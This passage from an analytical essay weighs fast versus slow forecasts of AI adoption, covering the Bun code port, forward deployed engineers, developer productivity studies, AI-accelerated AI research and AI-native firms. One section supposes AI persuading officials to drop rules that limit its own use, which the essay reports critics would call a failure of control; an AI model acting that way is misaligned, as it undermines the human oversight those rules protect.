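Sumner needed almost nobody's consent for the port. He chose the project, judged the result and merged the new code himself, but he was not yet confident enough to release it. Although Claude Code began using the port in mid-June, Willison found on July 19, more than nine weeks after the merge, that the new version of Bun was still available only in a test channel. In the meantime the team had carried out 11 rounds of security review, also with Claude, and kept looking for faults. The team may have had other reasons to wait. Still, once the labour had shrunk to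 11 days, most of the total time went to people becoming confident in the result.

The port also shows that people can be more willing to agree to a change when the work is faster. Sumner says his team would never have accepted a year without new features or bug fixes. According to Gergely, a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months often takes eighteen or more, because the old program keeps changing while they copy it. In an 11-day port, the old program has little time to change. This effect of faster work on consent supports the faster forecast, but the calculation with six years of labour and four of consent leaves it out.

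### Old business software and ordinary screens

A bank's payment program is harder to migrate than Bun. It may be forty years old, with few tests and many connections to programs that other departments own. An agent could run it on millions of past payments, record what it does and use the records as tests for a replacement. Agents seem well suited to this labour. But such tests would preserve the old program's mistakes along with its rules. If the program rounds interest in the customer's favour, someone at the bank has to decide whether that was intended. Gergely expects AI to speed up migrations only for projects as well engineered as Bun, which would exclude many of the systems that hold firms back.

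Agents might make some migrations unnecessary. Some agents can already read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard, so a firm can give one a login to the old program instead of building a special connection. If the agents were reliable enough, that would save much of the labour of connecting systems. Both camps accept that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to even book a flight this way.

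Using the screen also requires more trust. A special connection can limit an agent to three actions, such as opening a claim, adding a note and requesting a payment, while an agent with a clerk's login can do everything the clerk can. The firm has less software to build, but its security staff have to approve broader access.

### Engineers who work at the customer's office

If AI could already do the work of adoption, AI companies would have little need to send people to do it. In 2026 they hired such people, called "forward deployed engineers", as fast as they could. These engineers work inside a customer's organization and build AI systems around its needs. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their September 2025 guide that OpenAI's engineers were working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools such as personalized advice about pesticides. They saw this as a sign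 that AI companies were reluctantly accepting the hard work of adoption instead of counting on AGI to remove the obstacles.

Both leading companies then set up separate businesses for this work. On May 4, 2026, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a venture, later named Ode, whose engineers would identify where Claude could have the most impact in mid-sized firms and build systems for them. A week later, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*, DeployCo's engineers first diagnose a customer's needs, then choose a few workflows and connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. Most of this is the kind of labour in the upper half of the insurer's list.

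Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports that the two companies had about 800 of these engineers by mid-November, most of them hired within the previous year. Neither company discloses the number, so journalists at Barron's estimated it from LinkedIn profiles and the firms the companies had bought. The estimate is rough, but other reports are consistent with it. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) said in July that DeployCo's second purchase would give it hundreds of engineers, and Parekh (2026), in *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, puts Ode's team at about 160, citing the Wall Street Journal.

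Eight hundred engineers are too few to bring AI to a whole economy. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司* reports that, according to the head of OpenAI's programme, it usually places one to five engineers with a team for months to years. If an average customer needed three engineers for six months, 800 engineers could serve about 530 customers a year. DeployCo's investment partners alone own more than 2,000 companies that OpenAI regards as potential customers, and serving those companies at that rate would take nearly four years. Anthropic wants to train 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027, and OpenAI wants 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. These are targets, and a certificate may show only that someone has finished a course.

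The hiring is good evidence that AI could not do all the labour of adoption in 2026. The two companies have some of the best agents and would save a lot of money by sending those instead of people. But they have another motive for sending people. Emma Rowand, an analyst quoted by Mint, describes the ventures as a land grab, in which each company tries to make customers depend on it before the models become interchangeable. The number of engineers could also rise even as each one gets more done. If agents halved the time a project took, more firms could afford one, and the companies might hire even more people. The number of engineer-months per project would be a more useful figure, but outsiders cannot calculate it.

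That figure might fall even without better AI. The data company Palantir began sending engineers to its customers in the mid-2000s because its software was nearly unusable until someone adapted it. Some of what those engineers built became standard parts of the product. If the same happens with AI, the tenth bank to adopt it will need much less help than the first.

A team at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to a BBVA executive quoted by 赵. BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo, so it has an interest in telling a success story. One answer in five is also still wrong, and somebody has to catch those errors. But the team had lacked knowledge of how to build with agents, which is general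 rather than specific to banking, and a future agent could plausibly supply it.

### Why company projects stall

The most quoted figure about failed AI projects comes from a July 2025 report by researchers at MIT, who drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. Mint says they found that 95% of companies had seen no return on AI, while Costa says they found that 95% of pilot projects had no measurable effect on profit. These claims are very different, because a company that ran 20 pilots and succeeded with one would have a failure rate of 95% and might still have made money. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect on operating profit, which is hard to reconcile with Mint's version. The MIT research predates most companies' use of agents.

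Costa explains the failures by dividing a project into six stages: choosing a model, connecting it, governing it, redesigning the work, getting people to use it and turning that use into profit. If 60% of the projects that reached each stage passed it, only 4.7% would pass all six. He presents his own survival rates as illustrative, so their agreement with the 95% figure is not independent evidence for it. He also works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and his argument would suit any firm that sells help with deployment.

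Costa argues that the model seldom decides success, because the leading models are now almost equally good. That suggests switching between them won't help much, but a much better model still could, since all of today's models could be falling short in the same way. The central question is whether the quality of the model and the difficulty of deployment are separate problems, as he treats them. A model that could connect itself to a firm's systems and draft the new workflow would make at least two of his six stages easier.

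Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*. They conclude from their own projects that AI has already made it much cheaper to build a workflow for agents. They now see the main bottlenecks as deciding what to automate, learning what staff know and settling who is responsible for the result. If they are right, AI has started to do the work of its own adoption, and other delays have become more important, as the formula predicts. But some of the researchers work for the consultancies Deloitte and Accenture, and they evaluate their approach on a single small tourism business.

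Making tools easier to build can also create new work. In *The Semi-Executable Stack*, Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026) expect that when staff without programming skills can build their own tools, quality will vary more and the tools will depend on one another in hidden ways. Someone then has to test and maintain them. Feldt and colleagues also think organizations change slowly because of trust, incentives, politics, compliance, procurement and habits, most of which depend on people's consent. The paper, by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, is conceptual and reports no new measurements.

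None of this research records how much of a stalled project's time went to work and how much to waiting for a decision. Without that record, an 18-month project is consistent with either forecast.

### Knowledge that staff have never written down

An experienced claims clerk may know things the manual doesn't mention, such as that one hospital always enters the wrong admission date, or that a certain kind of water damage usually means the customer will claim again in spring. Bandara and colleagues think agents built without such knowledge handle ideal cases correctly but fail in real ones.

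An agent can recover some of what clerks know from records. If they have corrected the same hospital's dates 400 times, the pattern is in the database. The agent can also ask the clerks, but this depends on their consent, and they have little reason to share what they know if the firm plans to replace them.

People mostly acquire this kind of knowledge by doing the job. The agents that firms used in 2026 could do this only in a limited way, for example by keeping notes and rereading them before the next task. An agent that learned as a new employee does would change its habits after a correction and apply the lesson to cases its notes didn't describe. Strong AGI would have this ability by definition, but an AI system could acquire it while still being worse than people at many other things.

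An agent that could learn on the job would remove much of the limit. The insurer wouldn't have to write down everything its clerks know, because the agent could work beside them for a few months while they corrected it. Running many copies would also help, if they could share what they learned. A clerk who handles 20 claims a day sees a rule that matters in one claim in 1,000 about once every 50 working days. Agents handling all 2,000 of the firm's daily claims would see it about twice a day. But a rule about closing the annual accounts comes up once a year, however many copies are working.

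Some of the missing knowledge doesn't exist yet. Nobody has run an insurer where agents settle most of the claims, so no clerk can tell an agent how one should operate. Firms will have to find out by trying, as factory owners did with electric motors. Agents could propose more designs and test them faster, but a real trial involves customers, who may take a year to decide whether to renew.

Learning on the job would also make approval harder. Suppose a regulator approves an agent in March. By June, thousands of corrections have changed it, and nobody has examined the new version. The firm could stop the agent from learning after approval, which would lose much of the benefit, or test it continuously against a fixed set of old claims. Agents could run those tests, but the regulator would have to accept a new kind of approval that covers a process instead of a finished product.

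### Whether consent can be hastened

Agents can help by producing evidence. An agent that has settled 100,000 old claims overnight gives a committee results to judge, and the firm can then let it propose decisions on new claims while clerks still make the real ones. This should persuade people who hesitate because they don't know how often the agent fails. But they would want someone independent to check the results, since Epic's sepsis tool performed worse in hospitals than the company's own figures indicated. Some evidence also takes time to arrive. If customers have a year to appeal, the firm must wait at least that long to know the final rate of successful appeals.

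Persuasion is a less promising route, even though AI has become good at it. An argument can clear up a misunderstanding, but a clerk who opposes the plan because she would lose her job hasn't misunderstood it. Her union could also use AI to argue against the plan.

Paying people may work better. Suppose an insurer employs 200 claims clerks at $50,000 each, and agents can do their work for a tenth of the cost. The firm would save $9 million a year, so it could give every clerk two years' pay and recover the $20 million in just over two years. An AI company could also offer to cover losses from its agents' mistakes. Both offers become more attractive as agents become cheaper and more reliable, so better AI can indirectly speed up this kind of consent. Such offers are less likely to win over a regulator, who cannot accept a payment and may be protecting people outside the deal.

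Fewer people also have to agree to adoption when one person has authority over the others. A chief executive can order reluctant departments to use AI agents, and a new firm has no reluctant departments to persuade. But an insurer's chief executive can't order hospitals or courts to use them.

Alexander answers that laboratories could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That could include helping officials do their existing work faster, for example by summarizing applications so that a six-month backlog shrinks to a week. This doesn't require superintelligence, and officials would still make the decisions. Some may already work this way. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

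AI could also get officials to drop a requirement altogether. Alexander sees a possible feedback loop in which AI helps loosen the rules that limit its own use. This could be very fast if it worked. But many rules survive because some group wants them, and that group would still be there after an official changed her mind. She may also lack the power to repeal a law. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to the AI systems. They would presumably consider it a failure of control if an AI company's own system talked a regulator out of a safety rule, however much time it saved.

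### The observation that would decide it

Settling the question would take evidence from ordinary firms, not just a port by an AI company's own engineer or a count of the engineers AI companies employ. A firm with old software and staff who have something to lose would give an agent a login and a goal. Without engineers from the vendor, the agent would have to find where it could be used, connect to the firm's systems, learn what the staff know, and draft and test the new procedures. The firm's managers and regulators would then have to let it take over the work. If independent researchers found that many such firms went from first login to full use within a few months, and still worked that way a year later, the slower forecast would lose its main support.

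The same researchers should record how many hours people worked on each project and how many days it spent waiting for someone's decision. They would need to compare projects of similar size, because firms will attempt larger ones as agents improve. If the hours fell by 90% over several generations of agents while the waiting stayed the same, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about what holds organizations back, even if AI had learned to do every other part of the job. If the waiting also fell, because people agree faster to changes that are cheap, well tested and easy to reverse, Alexander would be right that better AI removes most of the obstacles, and AI short of superintelligence would have been enough to remove them.

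## Software firms and AI laboratories as the first test

A software company is about the easiest place for AI agents to change how people work. Its product is digital, and a test can show within minutes whether new code runs. Programmers tend to like new tools, and an ordinary app needs no regulator's approval. AI laboratories have the same advantages and get the newest models first.

Slow change in software would be strong evidence for the slower forecast, while fast change would be only weak evidence that other industries will follow. For example, someone who expects rapid change might give a 90% chance that most software firms will have reorganized around agents by 2028, while someone who expects slow change might give 50%. A person who starts out undecided between them should then put the chance that the first is right at 64% if the firms do reorganize, but only 17% if they don't.

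### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

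By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two other methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice.

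The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days.

AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Banks and insurers often depend on very old code, so they may gain less.

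Reviewers could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company did not have to undo more of its changes than before, but that measure can miss faults that take months to appear. The company relaxed a human check within months once it became a bottleneck, which is some evidence for Alexander's view that better AI removes obstacles. But the company could make that decision alone, which a hospital often can't.

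He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. They also could not measure the value of the added code.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the chain from code to value. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. Developers who used all three produced the following amounts, compared with what they would have produced without AI:

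| Measure | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers by the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally at a single stage, the result is

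output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *c* is the amount of code and *h* the human effort in checking and releasing it, each compared with its level before AI. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no further amount of code would raise it noticeably more. But output would double if *h* doubled too, so the ceiling depends on AI being unable to do the checking. The company that He and colleagues studied was already testing that assumption.

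Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the new software. More apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Either the extra apps were poor or people had trouble finding them.

This is good evidence that more code does not automatically produce more value, but app use can understate the value of new software. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may just take users from another. The study also leaves out software that firms write for themselves, such as a program that saves three accountants a day each month, because it would never appear in an app store.

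### The rest of an engineer's job

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study in their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, saying that agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases. Releases did rise far less than code, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the two figures cover different tools. The eightfold increase comes from agents that work alongside developers, which raised releases by 20%, while the 30% is for all three kinds of tool together.

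Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A team decides what to build, writes it, then checks it and answers for the result. AI has shortened the middle step, but they think better models alone will not automate the other two. When AI becomes good enough to make a decision, every competitor can delegate it too, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a firm an advantage. Someone must also be accountable for the product, and society can insist that this is a person.

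Narayanan earlier put the limit at a 1.5-fold speed-up, assuming that coding and debugging took a third of engineers' time. In research that he and Kapoor cite in the essay, coding takes between 9% and 61% of engineers' time, so the limit could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.6.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the evidence does not support reports of AI replacing programmers. The payments company Block attributed 4,000 layoffs to AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Federal Reserve economists found that software employment was still growing, though by about three percentage points a year less than they would have expected without AI. Over three years, that gap would leave about 9% fewer jobs than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create so much new demand that the number of engineers may rise.

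Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on jobs than on the pace of change, because a company could keep all its engineers and still reorganize completely around agents. Their claim about the last layer is the weakest part. They regard poorly supervised agents as rare and irresponsible, but admit that nobody has good data on how common they are. In the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on a much smaller share of changes than before, although the engineers presumably remained accountable for them.

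Lifland makes the best counter-argument, in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that were not a reply to the essay. He agrees that automating AI research takes more than coding. But he says some people expect automated coders to help build the missing abilities, or expect skills learned from coding to carry over to most of the remaining work. If so, deciding what to build depends partly on capability after all. Accountability would remain an obstacle, but a weaker one inside an AI laboratory, which can choose how closely people check an experiment.

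### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much more work gets done. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output by only 3.6%.

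Anthropic's code output has grown far more than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those lines, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what each engineer merged in 2024. Much of Claude's code therefore seems to add to what people wrote rather than replace it, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

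In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work qualified. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's finding, also in September, that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of research. Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace in this way, though it could also speed up work that people lead.

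That month OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

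All these figures come from companies that profit from looking advanced, and no outsider has checked them. Anthropic's report that its pace had not doubled is more credible because it makes the company's models look less powerful. The report doesn't refute *AI 2027*, in which AI research goes 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast only in January 2027.

The scenario's writers have judged their forecast more harshly. They estimated that the speed-up of AI research was advancing at only 17% of the pace they had predicted. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they now think AI helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and that the speed-up has since grown about as fast as they expected. But nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and Lifland calls their figure an educated guess.

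### Independent tests of AI research

Most tests of AI research use problems with a score that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended problems, the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

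The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. That fits the view in *AI 2027* that research taste is harder to automate than coding. It would also explain how Claude could write most of Anthropic's code without doubling the company's pace.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred answers that resembled their own. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology presented the work as its team's first step in studying open-ended research, so the work comes partly from one side of the dispute. Another small test had a similar result, though it used older models. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a group of AI agents attempt four research papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the fourth was accepted at an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

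Anthropic's own test of research judgement gave a more favourable result. Cunningham and colleagues report that its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Agents could do well on this test and still fail at open-ended questions, because choosing a better next step in a project that people have already set up is easier than running a whole project. The increase also suggests that judgement may improve with better models.

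### When acceleration would sustain itself

Research usually gets harder as a field matures, because people find the easy improvements first. AI can keep speeding up its own development only if each improvement helps research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even when companies stopped adding researchers and chips. In simplified notation, this happens when

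r × s × c > 1

- *r* is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *c* measures how much better algorithms improve the models. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An algorithm that is 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points, which makes *c* about 6.5.
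- *s* is how much research effort rises, in effect, when a model gains one point. A value of 0.15 means 15%.

With these values of *r* and *c*, *s* has to be above 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made the company's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured *s* directly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, so the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6. By this estimate, AI has made up for more than half of the growing difficulty of research.

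Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower figure would put the laboratories further below the threshold. But other reasonable assumptions would put them above it. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which even the average gain exceeds. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r*.

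The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has become self-sustaining. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped produce it, call it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want laboratories to publish more data, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff and computing.

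Progress can also be fast below the threshold, because companies keep adding chips and people. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting acceleration, either. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, and some of those have limited room to improve. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, for example, research cannot make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Once such limits are reached, progress would depend on the parts of research where AI helps least.

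### Whether the rest of the economy could still be slow

If a laboratory's AI improved fast enough, today's slow adoption elsewhere might not matter much. In *AI 2027*, automated researchers build an AI that can do almost any job, which then helps reorganize everything else. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues more broadly that such loops could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. It adds that even without superintelligence, other loops could transform society, though over five to 20 years rather than a few months.

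This depends on what kind of ability accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could keep getting better at writing efficient training code but improve slowly at handling insurance claims, if handling claims requires data the laboratory doesn't have. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and help chemists design new materials, while messier work changed slowly.

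A narrow acceleration could still become broad, for example if an AI system working to raise its benchmark scores found a way to learn from far fewer examples. But that is an open-ended research problem, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made little progress on problems of that kind.

Laboratories also depend on people outside them. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If better AI keeps requiring more chips, laboratories will need electricity, building permits and a lot of money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even minor obstacles to selling AI would slow the growth of revenue that could pay for more computing. For now, most of the money comes from investors rather than customers, so slow adoption might have little effect on the laboratories until investors begin to doubt that customers will ever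 pay enough.

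## Whether the fastest or the slowest adopters set the pace

AI laboratories can use a new model immediately, but most organizations can't. The two forecasts differ on whether the fastest adopters will speed up the rest or have to wait for them.

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. His example is the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 its owners released an update that he calls untested, and Grok declared itself "MechaHitler". They took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. He compares organizations that resist AI to the government archives that still resist computers, and thinks such holdouts matter less than the fact that the politician at the top of the government won office by being good at Twitter.

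The opposing claim is that a result that needs several parties' agreement can't come before the slowest of them agrees. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that structural changes often require collective action.

Whether the fastest or the slowest adopters set the pace depends on how many parties the work needs. Suppose five parties each have an even chance of being ready to use AI for some job within two years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one is ready is 97%, while the chance that all five are ready is 3%. One is enough when a single firm can finish the work and sell it to anyone, as with software, translation or product design. But a house sale may need all five, such as a buyer, a seller, a lender, a surveyor and a land registry. Even if an estate agent uses AI to write the advertisement in a minute,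 a slow registry still delays the sale.

The five organizations may not be independent, however. Fast adopters could make slow ones hurry, by example or by taking their customers.

### Employees who do not wait for permission

Alexander points out that many employees use AI against company policy. Besides doctors, he mentions programmers, citing a survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in which 62% used AI to help them code and another 14% planned to start soon.

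Employers' records miss some of this use. Chatterji and colleagues count only use of employer-managed ChatGPT workspaces, so a firm whose staff all use personal accounts would look like a non-adopter. In firms with these workspaces, early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones. If unofficial use follows the same pattern, its heaviest users are also early-career workers, who have the least power to change how their firm operates.

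Workers who secretly use AI can speed up only their own part of the work. Suppose a report passes through five people who each need a day for it. If one of them secretly uses AI and finishes in an hour, the report still takes more than four days. She may even hold on to it until the evening so that nobody asks how she did it.

Unofficial use matters more when it forces managers to act. A manager who finds half her team pasting customer records into personal chatbot accounts has to decide sooner than she had planned whether to ban the practice or pay for a secure version. This can speed up a firm's decision to adopt AI, but a report that now passes through five people will still do so until someone with authority changes the procedure.

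### Governments and armed forces

In the survey Alexander cites, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, while Gallup found that only 28% of all American employees used it regularly. Government staff may be ahead, but the survey of government employees may also have reached people who were unusually keen on AI.

Officials' use of AI affects other people only when it changes what the government does. An official can draft a regulation with AI in an afternoon, but an American agency must usually publish the draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Companies and campaigners can use AI to write longer comments, which gives the agency more to answer. But a tariff order can take effect within days, so the disputed story of the chatbot's tariff formula is a better example for Alexander's argument than the survey is.

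Armed forces have the strongest reason to follow a fast adopter, because an enemy can use a new weapon without their consent and falling behind can be fatal. The evidence that they use AI heavily is weaker. Alexander cites the US Defense Department's $800 million of contracts, but concludes only that the department seems to be planning to use AI "for something". The contracts are worth about $270 for each of its roughly three million military and civilian staff. The total could pay for a few experimental projects or a year of chatbots for everyone. Secrecy also makes military use harder to measure than office use. Even if an army planned its operations with AI, that alone would not change how civilian businesses such as insurers operate.

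### New firms built around AI

Firms that refuse to change can lose their customers to firms that started with AI. Suppose a group of entrants begins with a fraction *s* of a market, and the ratio of its share to the incumbents' share grows by a factor *g* each year. The entrants have half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes this many years:

ln((1 − s) / s) / ln g

If they start at 1%, the ratio is 1 to 99. The time to reach larger shares depends heavily on how fast it grows:

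| Yearly growth of the ratio | Years to 10% of the market | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 25 | 37 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |

Retail gives a rough idea of how fast customers have switched in the past. Online shopping made up about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and about 16% in 2024, so its ratio to other sales grew by about 13% a year. At that rate, online shopping would take nearly 38 years to go from 1% to half the market. New firms won customers even more slowly, because established chains such as Walmart made some of the online sales. An accounting firm built around AI needs no warehouses and might grow faster, but customers would have to switch much faster than they did in retail for it to reach half its market in 11 years.

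Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer staff than other start-ups of the same industry and cohort, with comparable valuations. The proportions of managers and entry-level workers on their staff were each about 15% lower than in the other start-ups.

The difference seems to come from what these firms sell rather than the tools their staff use. According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, firms with AI built into their products had about ten fewer employees than similar firms. Mentioning AI coding tools in job advertisements did not predict a smaller staff, which suggests that incumbents may not catch up by buying their employees chatbots.

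These results do not yet show that entrants are winning. In the larger of the study's two samples, AI start-ups had 12% fewer staff but were worth 76% more per employee. If valuations were equal, 12% fewer staff would raise value per employee by only about 14%. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects investors paying more for AI start-ups, and investors can be wrong. Kim and Koning also caution that their findings are correlations.

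Revenue is better evidence than valuations. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes Lovable, an AI software company that had 146 employees and more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue by March 2026, or about $2.74 million per employee. But the figure was already $2.2 million in July 2025, when Lovable had 45 employees, so its revenue grew only a little faster than its staff. Lovable is also a conspicuous success, and the typical start-up surely earns far less.

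Epoch AI, a research group, finds very high revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic too, though it had to estimate their recent staff numbers and notes that the measure varies greatly between industries. Because these companies sell AI itself, their revenue is weak evidence about whether an insurer or accounting firm built around AI could take customers from an older rival.

Among large established companies, the advantage from AI is less clear. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee up to 2025. Incumbents may have left an opening for entrants, or AI may not yet give most firms much of an advantage.

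*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites two studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI can help most. However, the number of extra entrants matters less than how fast they grow. If 20% more start-ups raised entrants' initial market share from 1% to 1.2%, and the ratio of their share to incumbents' share grew by 50% a year, entrants would reach half the market less than six months sooner.

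The calculation assumes a constant growth rate. Growth usually slows as firms get larger, but the biggest AI companies' growth has not. In Epoch AI's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 7.5-fold up to August 2026. Some of that revenue comes from incumbents, which can buy the same models as entrants. Many large companies, for example, have bought ChatGPT Enterprise.

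Incumbents can also learn from entrants. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers told some of the firms how others had reorganized around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. An old insurer has more procedures to undo than a start-up, so it might gain less from such information. But if incumbents can copy entrants, the entrants will win fewer customers and the industry will change anyway, so the time entrants need to win half the market would overstate how long the change takes.

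### Lawyers, opponents and judges

Lawyers have adopted AI quickly, so law should be a good example for Alexander. But *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that clients won't get the results they want more cheaply unless the legal system changes.

One obstacle is that American states forbid people without a law licence to apply the law to someone's particular circumstances, and it is unclear whether an AI system that does so breaks these rules. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's check-box form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. More than 70% of defendants in such cases lose because they never respond. Upsolve asked a federal court to protect its volunteers from these rules and won, but an appeals court removed the protection in September 2025. A company offering AI legal advice has good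 reason to hesitate if even volunteers helping with a simple form face legal risk.

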